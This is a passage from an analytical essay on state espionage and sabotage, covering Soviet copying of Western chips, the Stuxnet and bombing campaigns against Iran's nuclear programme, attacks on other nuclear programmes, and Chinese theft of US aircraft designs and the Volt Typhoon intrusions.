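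Soviet engineers often succeeded in copying Western chips. Pentagon analysts traced most Soviet integrated circuits to a Western original, and one copy of an Intel processor kept the equivalent part number. Copied Texas Instruments chips had gone into Soviet missiles and other weapons since the mid-1970s and brought important improvements.

The Soviets struggled to catch up by copying because American companies kept developing new chips. If a new generation appears every two years and copying takes four, the copier remains two generations behind, however good the copies are. Copying also gets harder as chips become more complex. The Pentagon's analysts thought that the Soviets had recently narrowed the gap, but expected it to widen again because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and also master the production process. Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science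 adviser, later put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at fifteen years.

The Soviet chip industry lagged for reasons besides copying. In a Big Think article, Miller points out that American chipmakers had suppliers in Asia and Europe and a huge civilian market that paid for further research. The Soviet Union had neither, so it would probably have lagged even if Shokin had backed his own designers. Soviet electronics was already more than a decade behind when Weiss made his proposal, so the faulty CIA chips that Big Think also blames do not explain that gap.

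Stealing technology still made sense for a country that could not buy the best of it openly. The Stasi's science and technology section had only about 260 full-time staff in 1988, not counting its informants or the engineers who used their material. The mistake was to let copying replace original design in a field that changed as quickly as microchips. A stolen bomb design remained useful for years, and Soviet physicists went on to test a design of their own. Chip designers ordered to copy an existing American product had much less chance to learn how to make its successor.

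## The sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme

For about twenty years the United States and Israel have tried to slow Iran's nuclear programme, which they had no wish to copy. At first they used faulty parts, malware, explosions and the killing of scientists. In June 2025 they began to bomb the programme openly. Neither government has formally acknowledged the Stuxnet malware, and the evidence for several other operations consists of Iranian accusations and press reports, but few researchers doubt that the two governments were responsible for the campaign as a whole.

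Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, say it included organised work on weapons until 2003, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Since then the dispute has mostly been about enrichment. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that its lighter and heavier forms separate. The same machines can produce uranium for power stations, which typically use it enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, or for bombs, which use about 90 per cent.

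### Why there was little to steal

Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was based on stolen designs. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took them from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) calls the IR-1 unreliable and notes that the Dutch design also broke too often. American engineers had enriched uranium since the Second World War and had nothing to learn from the IR-1, and most experts believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s.

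The two governments still spied on Iran a great deal. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. But the two governments wanted to find out what Iran had done and expose it, and had no interest in copying its centrifuges, because their aim was always to deny Iran a nuclear capability.

The programme also had the bottlenecks that make sabotage attractive. In the 2000s almost all enrichment took place at Natanz, with some equipment from abroad. Iran bought frequency converters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, from German, Turkish and other suppliers. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) explains that once Siemens stopped selling Iran its industrial controllers, Iran could get more only through illicit trade. Iranian engineers could hardly complain to the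 manufacturer about a fault in a smuggled part, and the Soviet engineers who received the CIA's altered goods had the same problem.

Iran's programme was small compared with something like the German arms industry, but it had more vital sites than the programmes of Iraq and Syria. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann writes that Israel had to destroy only one vital site in each of those two countries, but he lists six in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set the programme back significantly.

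### Faulty parts and Stuxnet

The sabotage seems to have begun with supplies. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service tampered with Turkish frequency converters at the Natanz pilot plant but did only limited damage. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that fifty centrifuges exploded in 2006 because someone had manipulated their power supplies.

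Stuxnet was malware that worked through a plant's control software, changing the speed of the centrifuges for short periods and hiding the changes from the operators. The control systems had no internet connection, so an employee probably carried the malware in without knowing it. If the target was Natanz, the attackers must have known details of its equipment that Iran had never shown the IAEA. The sabotage therefore probably followed a long period of spying.

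In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant. Albright and colleagues found this from the IAEA's quarterly reports and inferred that the machines had broken. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak in November 2009, so it lost more than a tenth of them. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year, or about 220 machines a quarter in a plant of that size. If 1,000 broke within one quarter, that was between four and five times the normal rate.

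Stuxnet may not have caused all of this damage. Most of the visible trouble was in the second of the plant's large sections, where the centrifuges may have been badly made, although Albright and colleagues thought it odd that bad workmanship should take so long to show. They also could not confirm that the plant used the kinds of frequency converter that Stuxnet could attack. Iranian officials disagreed about the damage. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges, whereas Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran the Atomic Energy Organization, claimed that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

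### How output rose while machines broke

The plant's performance improved during the months when it lost the machines. Albright and Walrond calculated the average enrichment work per centrifuge, in separative work units per year. Their figures are ranges because the number of working machines changed within each period.

| Period | Work per enriching centrifuge |
|---|---|
| June–July 2009 | 0.51–0.54 |
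| August–October 2009 | 0.55–0.64 |
| Late November 2009–January 2010 | 0.88–0.92 |
| May–August 2010 | 0.90–0.92 |
| May–August 2011 | 0.74 |

Iran had about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium in the spring of 2009, and fewer than 4,000 that winter. But a plant with fewer centrifuges can produce more if each one does more work. If 5,000 machines each do 0.5 units of work a year, the plant does 2,500. If 3,900 machines each do 0.9, it does about 3,500, which is 40 per cent more. *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones, 2011) found a similar rise in the amount of uranium. By early 2011 Iran was making about 90 kilograms of 3.5 per cent enriched uranium a month, 60 per cent more than in 2009.

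One reason is that many of the lost machines were no longer producing anything. The damaged section had 18 groups of centrifuges, called cascades. Operators were feeding uranium gas into 12 of them in June 2009, but only six by November. In February 2010 inspectors reported that Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, but six were still enriching. The breakage that winter therefore did little to reduce output. If Stuxnet reduced output, it probably did so earlier, when operators stopped feeding half of the section's working cascades.

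Albright and Walrond also suggest that the centrifuges that kept running, mostly in the older section, had always been the better ones. This can explain the higher average output but not the higher total, because removing weak machines does not raise the output of the others. The remaining machines must have performed better than before. Operators may have solved some of the problems that had limited output in 2009, and Albright and colleagues think they may have quickly replaced broken centrifuges in the cascades that were still enriching. The plant had considerable spare capacity, with thousands of installed machines standing idle.

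### Whether Stuxnet delayed the programme

Jones concluded that Iran was making progress "completely unimpeded by any Western counteraction". Ivanka Barzashka largely agreed in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), describing the evidence of damage as circumstantial and the 2009 version of Stuxnet as neither very effective nor well timed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her view that Iran may even have gained from the attack, because its engineers became more careful about security while outsiders believed the programme had suffered a major setback and left it to "progress quietly".

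Barzashka accepts that output might have grown faster without the attack. This concession is important because a delay is measured against what Iran would otherwise have produced, so output can rise throughout a delay. Albright's institute took a middle position. In February 2011 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted its judgement that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the growth of the uranium stockpile. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, thought there was "at best" a temporary slowdown in the rate of enrichment.

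A rough calculation supports Lindsay. If Stuxnet deprived Iran of 1,000 working centrifuges for a whole year, the loss would have been about a fifth of a year's output, or ten weeks' worth, since about 5,200 were enriching in early 2011. Even this is probably an overestimate, because Iran had many idle machines it could have put into use.

However, the damage may have lasted longer than the breakage suggests. By 2011 Iran needed about 5,860 centrifuges to make as much enriched uranium as 4,820 would have made the year before. Albright and Walrond thought altered speeds might have shortened the lives of machines that did not break at once, though they also blamed age and poor manufacture. Sanctions had left Iran short of a special steel for new IR-1s, so replacing each broken machine used up part of a limited supply. In November 2010 inspectors found that enrichment at Natanz had stopped for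 a time. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called the halt mysterious and said Stuxnet might have caused it.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton compared what Stuxnet cost the attackers with what it cost Iran. She concluded that the attackers very probably spent far more, since precise physical damage requires a great deal of skilled work. But she also estimated that both sides valued the outcome at roughly a hundred times what they spent, so cost was unlikely to have determined either side's decisions. A government that fears a hostile nuclear power may be willing to pay a lot for a ten-week delay, but it would still want to know whether sanctions or bribing a supplier could have achieved the same delay for less.

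### Killings and explosions, 2010–2021

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers whom the press linked to the nuclear programme. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb attack in November 2010 and became head of the Atomic Energy Organization a few months later. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence services regarded as the leader of the earlier weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for the killings.

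Killing a scientist in the street is an unusual kind of sabotage because the killer does not have to get inside the programme. It removes tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing the work and not from documents, and may frighten the victim's colleagues into leaving. This should do the most damage when only a few people have that skill. But by 2010 Iranian engineers had spent years building and running centrifuges, and the nuclear centre at Isfahan alone employs thousands of scientists. The killings may have disrupted particular projects, though it is hard to say how many months of delay they caused.

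On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked much of a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. On 11 April 2021 another cut the power to the underground enrichment halls. A sudden loss of power can break centrifuges because operators cannot slow them down safely. Both attacks were better chosen than destroying idle IR-1s, since the first damaged Iran's ability to make new machines and the second could damage many working ones at once.

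Within a week of the second explosion, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level until then, and President Hassan Rouhani presented the step as a response to the sabotage. The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers had limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but Donald Trump had withdrawn the United States from it in 2018. Iran had been breaking the limits since 2019 and was negotiating to restore them, so it might have gone to 60 per cent anyway to strengthen its position, but the sabotage at least gave it an occasion to do so. Iran could replace the machines the attackers had destroyed, and it soon had a stockpile enriched much closer to the level needed for a bomb.

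### The attacks of June 2025 and the programme in late 2026

By the summer of 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. Sabotaging centrifuges could slow the growth of the stockpile but could not remove it. Iran also had a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. If Israeli and American leaders thought they had little time left, they had little reason to attempt another slow operation with uncertain results.

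Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three on 22 June, according to the text of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published. These attacks were overt, although Israeli agents also carried out sabotage inside Iran. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant known to inspectors. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear facilities in that war too. The intense fighting wound down in April, but by mid-November the two sides had not begun serious negotiations on limiting Iran's nuclear work.

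The bombing did much more physical damage than any sabotage had. In October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that remote monitoring had shown no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, but that nothing could replace access to the sites, as Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites but 440 kg of uranium* reports. Workers could be assembling centrifuges in a building that looks like an ordinary workshop in satellite images.

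The uranium is a bigger unknown. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or account for 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In June Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched stock was still near a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit that plant on the day the bombing began, but they have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is.

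The IAEA cannot rule out diversion because it lacks information, which does not show that Iran has diverted anything. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June 2025, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement that September let inspectors return to some undamaged facilities, but Iran declared it void in November. By late 2026 inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power plant. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such step in twenty years.

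Open force also deprived the attackers of information they had been getting without recruiting anyone. Before the bombing, inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day, and foreign governments learned what they found from the agency's reports. The United States is now offering a reward of 20 million dollars for information about the programme. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that the agency probably wanted to inspect the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). His accusation was self-serving, but an attacker would learn from an inspection which targets to hit again.

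### Attacks on other nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Their statistical tests found that the main factors making such cases more likely were earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and conflicting foreign policy interests. In the published version, the coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006). Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is uncertain. Other researchers later obtained the same figure from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. Because states rarely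 attack nuclear facilities, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) had few attacks to study.

They found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers, which counts against the idea that states attack mainly when the victim cannot hit back. But their data include serious plans as well as attacks, and such fears may have little influence on whether leaders ask for a plan but still stop them from carrying it out. Fuhrmann gives several examples. India abandoned plans to raid Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials feared condemnation, and American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences.

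Among sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those made in peacetime delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime raids caused less delay, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks tended to come well before the target was close to a bomb, when a programme has the fewest sites and the least spare equipment but the attacker has the weakest legal case.

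Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 is the best-known early attack on a nuclear programme. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, under IAEA inspection. In August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had temporarily set back Iraq's research but might have increased its interest in a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021).

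*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to reach a similar but stronger conclusion. Iraq had no weapons programme before Israel's raid. The raid made Saddam Hussein's government more determined to build a bomb and led it to start a secret programme, which had to take a harder and slower technical route than a reactor would have offered. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

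Syria's case suggests that an attack does not always push a government towards a bomb. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. The Syrians bulldozed the ruins, and no comparable Syrian project has come to light since. Syria had lost its one vital site, depended on a foreign partner to replace it, and was in civil war four years later. Attacks seem less likely to have that effect where the government lacks the money, skill or stability to start again.

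### Delay and the wish for a bomb

Months of delay are the usual measure of success in these cases, but they can mislead. As far as is publicly known, Iran's government has never set a date for building a bomb, so nobody can say how much sabotage has delayed one. Analysts instead estimate how long Iran would need if it decided to build one. Jones thought in early 2011 that Iran could enrich enough uranium for a single weapon in a little over two months. That estimate excludes the time needed to build the weapon itself. If another part of the work would have taken longer anyway, breaking centrifuges does not delay the weapon.

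A delay is also valuable only if the attacker can use it. Stuxnet slowed enrichment by perhaps ten weeks, five years before the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium still grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, the year of the interim agreement. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, argues that Stuxnet held up enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach the 2015 agreement, but the delay seems too short for that. Sabotage may have helped more by persuading Israeli leaders that it was working, which would have given them less reason to bomb Iran while talks were still possible. Barzashka thought the same false confidence benefited Iran.

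The case against attacking is that it may make the victim want a bomb more, which could cancel the benefit of delay. Suppose a government has a 20 per cent chance of deciding to build a bomb, and will succeed unless something stops it first. An attack sets it back by two years, and in each of those years there is a 10 per cent chance that an agreement or a change of government ends the programme. The chance of a bomb falls to 20 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16 per cent. But if the attack also raises the chance of a decision to build from 20 to 25 per cent, the chance of a bomb is about 20 per cent, the same as without an attack.

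If an attack causes a ten-week delay, raising the chance of a decision to build by less than half a percentage point is enough to cancel the benefit. But if the yearly chance of ending the programme is 30 per cent, the attack remains worthwhile after two years unless it more than doubles the chance of a decision to build. Attackers therefore need some idea of how they will use the time. Secret sabotage lets the victim call the damage an accident and avoid responding, though Rouhani did not do this in 2021.

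The bombing since June 2025 has delayed Iran's nuclear programme by well over a year, and possibly much more, but it has not led to an agreement. Iran says that inspectors cannot return until the war has ended permanently and its other conditions have been met. Some Iranians are calling for their country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons. These calls may be a bargaining tactic and may have little to do with what the leadership intends. If the leadership does intend to build a bomb, the missing 440 kilograms of uranium would be the most useful material it has left, because uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already undergone most of the enrichment needed for a weapon.

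## Chinese theft of American weapons designs

Unlike the United States and Israel, which had nothing to copy in Iran's nuclear programme, China has had much to copy from American arms makers. When it began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, its experience of producing combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. American officials accuse Chinese intelligence services of stealing data on several American military aircraft since then, which China's government denies. In the known cases, the spies and hackers collected information and, as far as anyone has shown, damaged nothing.

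### The Su Bin case

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, owned a small company that specialised in aircraft cable harnesses. According to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, this gave him contacts across the defence industry. In March 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring from 2008 to 2014 with two people in China to break into American computer networks, including Boeing's. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* describes his partners as Chinese military officers. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

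The officers could get into the networks but needed help recognising what was worth taking. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) shows how Su helped. In January 2010 he sent one officer a 1,467-page list of Boeing files, on which he had highlighted 146 files and folders. At least nineteen of these had "test" or "testing" in their names. He also translated stolen documents, showed some to experts in China, and edited reports for Chinese military intelligence on the documents' value.

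Much of the material concerned the C-17, a large military transport aircraft. One of the hackers claimed to have taken 85,000 C-17 files, while Air Force investigators put the number of files taken from Boeing at more than 630,000. Prosecutors estimated that seven C-17 manuals had cost between $1.5 million and $1.9 million to produce. A defence expert who had not seen the manuals estimated about $742,000. Neither estimate measures the files' value to China. Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016) reports that Su expected "big money" for the C-17 data and called a Chinese company "too stingy" for paying $5,000.

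Su and his partners also obtained pictures of a training presentation on the device that ejects missiles from inside the F-22 stealth fighter, and a flight test plan for the newer F-35. Engineers at Lockheed Martin, the main contractor for the F-35, had spent almost 60,000 hours on the test plan, which set out how many aircraft and flights they would need and which instruments and techniques they would use. A rival could use it to learn how an experienced manufacturer organises testing, but would still have to fly its own aircraft and fix any problems. The plan dated from 2001, and Su sent his translation in May 2012.

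*Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (AIN, 2016) quotes emails in which Su wrote that such documents would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels" and stand on the giant's shoulders. He was trying to sell the data, so he had reason to exaggerate. The article also reports that the C-17 files have been credited with helping China develop the Y-20, a transport aircraft that looks much like the C-17. But the Y-20 first flew in January 2013, only three years after Su chose his files, so its designers had probably settled its basic shape before they saw them. The files more likely helped with details and testing.

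### The F-35 data and jet engines

The reported losses of F-35 data go well beyond one test plan, but the public evidence for them is weaker because no court has examined it. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics. Lockheed Martin said it knew of no loss of classified information. In 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published an American intelligence document, leaked by Edward Snowden, that listed radar designs and engine drawings among the material Chinese hackers had taken. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

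Gilli and Gilli (2019) write in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that Chinese hackers gained access to about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, in intrusions in 2007, 2009 and 2011. A leaked document gives the same figure for a much wider set of stolen files, including personnel records and refuelling schedules. That figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of the F-35's design China obtained.

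Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, sought knowledge from employees of American aviation companies by inviting them to China, ostensibly to give university lectures, and paying their travel costs and a stipend. According to Fox Business' *Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years for espionage targeting GE Aviation* (2022), he wanted GE's composite fan module, the large fan at the front of a jet engine with its casing, which no other company had managed to duplicate. Police arrested him in Belgium in April 2018 while he was trying to meet a GE employee, according to FLYING's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage*.

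An American jury convicted Xu in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to twenty years. The US Department of Justice lists two counts of conspiracy and two of attempt, so the verdict does not show that China obtained the fan module. China's foreign ministry called the case a fabrication. Such denials carry little weight against a jury's verdict or Su's guilty plea, but they deserve more attention where the evidence comes from leaks and unnamed officials, as it largely does for the F-35.

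### Why a stolen design is hard to build

In 2017 China put its first stealth fighter, the J-20, into service. Gilli and Gilli considered it clearly inferior to the F-22, despite everything China had stolen. Their explanation has three premises:

- Advanced weapons have become far more complex since the late nineteenth century.
- Absorption, which means turning stolen information into a working product, therefore takes more skill and equipment, and much of this is useful only for making weapons.
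- More of the necessary knowledge is tacit, and large organisations hold it collectively, so neither files nor defectors carry much of it.

They conclude that a copier now saves much less time and money than it once did.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software code, and the F-35 uses 5.6 million. Problems can grow faster than the number of parts because any two parts may interfere with each other. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n parts, so 500 parts form about 125,000 pairs and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. The real growth in problems is much smaller because most pairs never affect each other, and good designers work to keep them from doing so. But someone copying an aircraft may not know which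 pairs the original designers had to worry about.

Absorbing stolen designs is difficult because tiny errors can ruin the result. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that protruded less than an eighth of an inch made it more visible to radar. Gilli and Gilli argue that a country's civilian factories are little help with such work because no commercial company needs the same precision. In their example, Soviet spies obtained information on how Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. However, a state can sometimes buy the equipment it lacks, as the Soviet Union did when it illegally bought suitable machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba.

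China's experience with Russian aircraft is better evidence of how well it could absorb foreign technology, because it had a licence to build the Su-27 fighter and Russian experts to train its workers, as well as drawings. In 2004 China broke the agreement and later made its own version. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the Su-27's engines. Since China had this much trouble even with a licence and Russian training, stolen files alone were unlikely to be enough.

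For the third premise, Gilli and Gilli point out that more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could take only a small part of what they knew. Many of the engineers' choices also rested on experience they could not easily have put into words. Xu's lecture invitations suggest that Chinese intelligence understood this, because engineers can explain what drawings leave out.

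The best-known study of tacit knowledge in weapons work is the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They drew on the history of nuclear programmes and the recollections of weapons designers, and argued that if a generation of designers died without training successors, later scientists would have to partly reinvent the bomb. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen. The designers insisted that computer programs with up to a million lines of code did not replace human judgement.

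MacKenzie and Spinardi also note that Soviet scientists took about four years to copy the first American plutonium bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain took longer still, although British scientists had worked on the original. These comparisons prove less than they seem to, because a uranium shortage delayed the Soviet bomb and both countries had to build plants to make plutonium. Britain's delay even suggests that having some of the original scientists is not enough without the plants. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a state willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

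A country that struggled to copy its own work would be a cleaner example. Gilli and Gilli cite Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads that officials needed to make again after production had stopped. This took ten years and more than 90 million dollars, partly because almost all the experienced staff had left. But there were also few written records of the process, so the loss of tacit knowledge does not explain the whole delay, and a thief with good records might have done better.

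### Did theft save China any time?

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing China's J-20 fighter with Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships and made poor use of the British secrets it obtained, but it still produced comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, against 2.45 per cent of British ones. China needed about twenty years to develop the J-20, about as long as the United States took to develop the F-22.

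Robert Farley, a specialist in military affairs, objects in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the Dreadnought combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth came from cutting-edge research, so the two cases differ in type of innovation as well as date. Gilli and Gilli reply in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the growth in complexity over 150 years outweighs such differences. They are probably right that a modern warship is also much harder to copy than the Dreadnought was, but with only two cases it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from complexity.

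China's progress can also be seen as fast. Its industry started from Soviet designs of the 1950s and produced a stealth fighter in twenty years, an advance that took the Americans about half a century. Some of that progress came from lawful purchases and foreign partners, and some may have come from theft. Measuring theft's contribution would require knowing how long China would have taken without it.

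The J-20 is also a difficult case for judging how much theft helped China, because it was already flying in January 2011, sixteen months before Su translated the F-35 test plan. By then its designers could no longer easily have changed its shape or main systems. Later aircraft and upgrades had much more opportunity to benefit from the stolen data.

Gilli and Gilli also compare costs, citing estimates of 100 to 120 million dollars for each J-20 and 143 million for each F-22. They describe this as a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but the figures imply 16 to 30 per cent. Even that saving may reflect lower Chinese wages or a less capable aircraft, and outsiders can only guess at the J-20's price.

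Engines were China's biggest problem. It spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, yet in November 2018 three of the four J-20s at its main air show flew with Russian ones. Chinese manufacturers have since made their own engines standard on the J-20 and have flown it with the more powerful WS-15, the engine they had always planned to use. By 2025, outside analysts estimated that China had well over 200 J-20s, more than the total number of F-22s ever built. China showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and a naval version took off from an aircraft carrier the following year. Two large tailless aircraft, which many analysts took for prototypes of the next generation, appeared over Chinese cities in December 2024.

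This record has made the more pessimistic judgements of 2019 outdated. Part of Gilli and Gilli's argument still stands, because they said that China might catch up and denied only that it could do so cheaply and quickly. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they also warned that being second may be of little use, since a stealth aircraft has to evade radars that keep improving. No J-20 is known to have fought a modern air force, so nobody outside the Chinese and American governments can say with confidence how it compares with an F-22 or F-35.

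Similar requirements produce similar shapes, so the J-35A's resemblance to the F-35, though often taken as a sign of theft, does not establish it. The J-35A also has two engines where the F-35 has one, so much of the inside must be different. There is some evidence of theft in submarine design. CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* notes that China made its nuclear submarines quieter in about half the time the United States and the Soviet Union had needed. Because China was usually slower with other advanced technologies, the article raises the possibility that espionage helped.

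Theft and investment probably worked together. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) describes a Chinese military that put most of its technical effort into adopting and integrating other countries' inventions. Suppose a new fighter needs twelve years of work on the airframe and electronics and, in parallel, fifteen on the engine. Stolen data that cuts the airframe and electronics work to nine years saves no time overall, because the engine still takes fifteen. But if heavy spending cuts the engine work to ten years, the stolen data saves two years, because the aircraft is ready in ten years instead of twelve.

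China may have less reason to steal designs now than it had in 2010, because its own research has improved. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) argues that Western observers have been slow to stop seeing the country as a copycat, and cites Chinese-designed chips and world-leading work in quantum communication. But a country can lead in one technology and still trail in another, as China does in jet engines.

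### Volt Typhoon and the timing of sabotage

American officials say that hackers working for the Chinese state have also prepared to disrupt civilian infrastructure in a major crisis or war. In February 2024 American agencies and several allied governments reported that the group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, which has important military bases. In some networks it had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing for disruption partly because the targets held little that a spy would normally want.

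China's foreign ministry called the report disinformation, and a Chinese government agency blamed a criminal group. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had made remarks at a meeting in Geneva that the Americans present took as an indirect admission that China was behind the intrusions, and that the intrusions were connected with American support for Taiwan. This account comes only from the American side. No disruption by Volt Typhoon is publicly known, so its intrusions still count as espionage if operators are judged by what they have done so far. Some may even be ordinary spying, since access to a port's computers can reveal when military cargo is moving, though five years of access to a water company's systems is harder to explain that way.

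Known Chinese operations against the American arms industry and armed forces have continued to collect information. An engineer who had spent ten years at the missile maker Raytheon was sentenced to 38 months in prison for exporting sensitive military technology to China (US Department of Justice, *Former Raytheon Engineer Sentenced for Exporting Sensitive Military Related Technology to China*). A sailor convicted in August 2025 of selling defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for 12,000 dollars was sentenced to 200 months (US Department of Justice, *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*).

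The simplest explanation for the difference is that China would risk losing a source of new designs if it sabotaged an arms maker, while a water company has almost no secrets to steal.

Timing matters just as much. Engineers may need a decade to turn a stolen design into an aircraft, so a state has to steal well before any fighting starts. Cutting off a port's electricity has an immediate effect, but it may last only days. In peacetime the port would lose some business, and the utility would repair the damage and remove the intruders. If American ships had to load there within a week to reach Taiwan in time, a few days without power could affect the outcome of a campaign. The risk of retaliation would also matter less by then.

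However, access held in reserve may not last. If a utility has a 1 per cent chance of finding intruders each month, the intruders have about a 55 per cent chance of remaining undetected for five years. If the monthly chance of discovery is 5 per cent, their chance of remaining that long is below 5 per cent. A state that wants some of its access to survive until an unpredictable crisis therefore has to break into many networks and keep replacing the access it loses. This would fit Volt Typhoon's wide range of targets.

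China was far enough behind to gain more from the F-35's designs than from delaying the aircraft by a few months, which may explain why it did not sabotage the F-35 during development. Sabotage might also have failed. If Gilli and Gilli are right that a minor software fault can ground an aircraft, complexity makes a weapon easier to break as well as harder to copy. But developers spend years testing for such faults and would probably have found a planted one along with many others. Or the intruders may have been able to read files but not change the aircraft's software.

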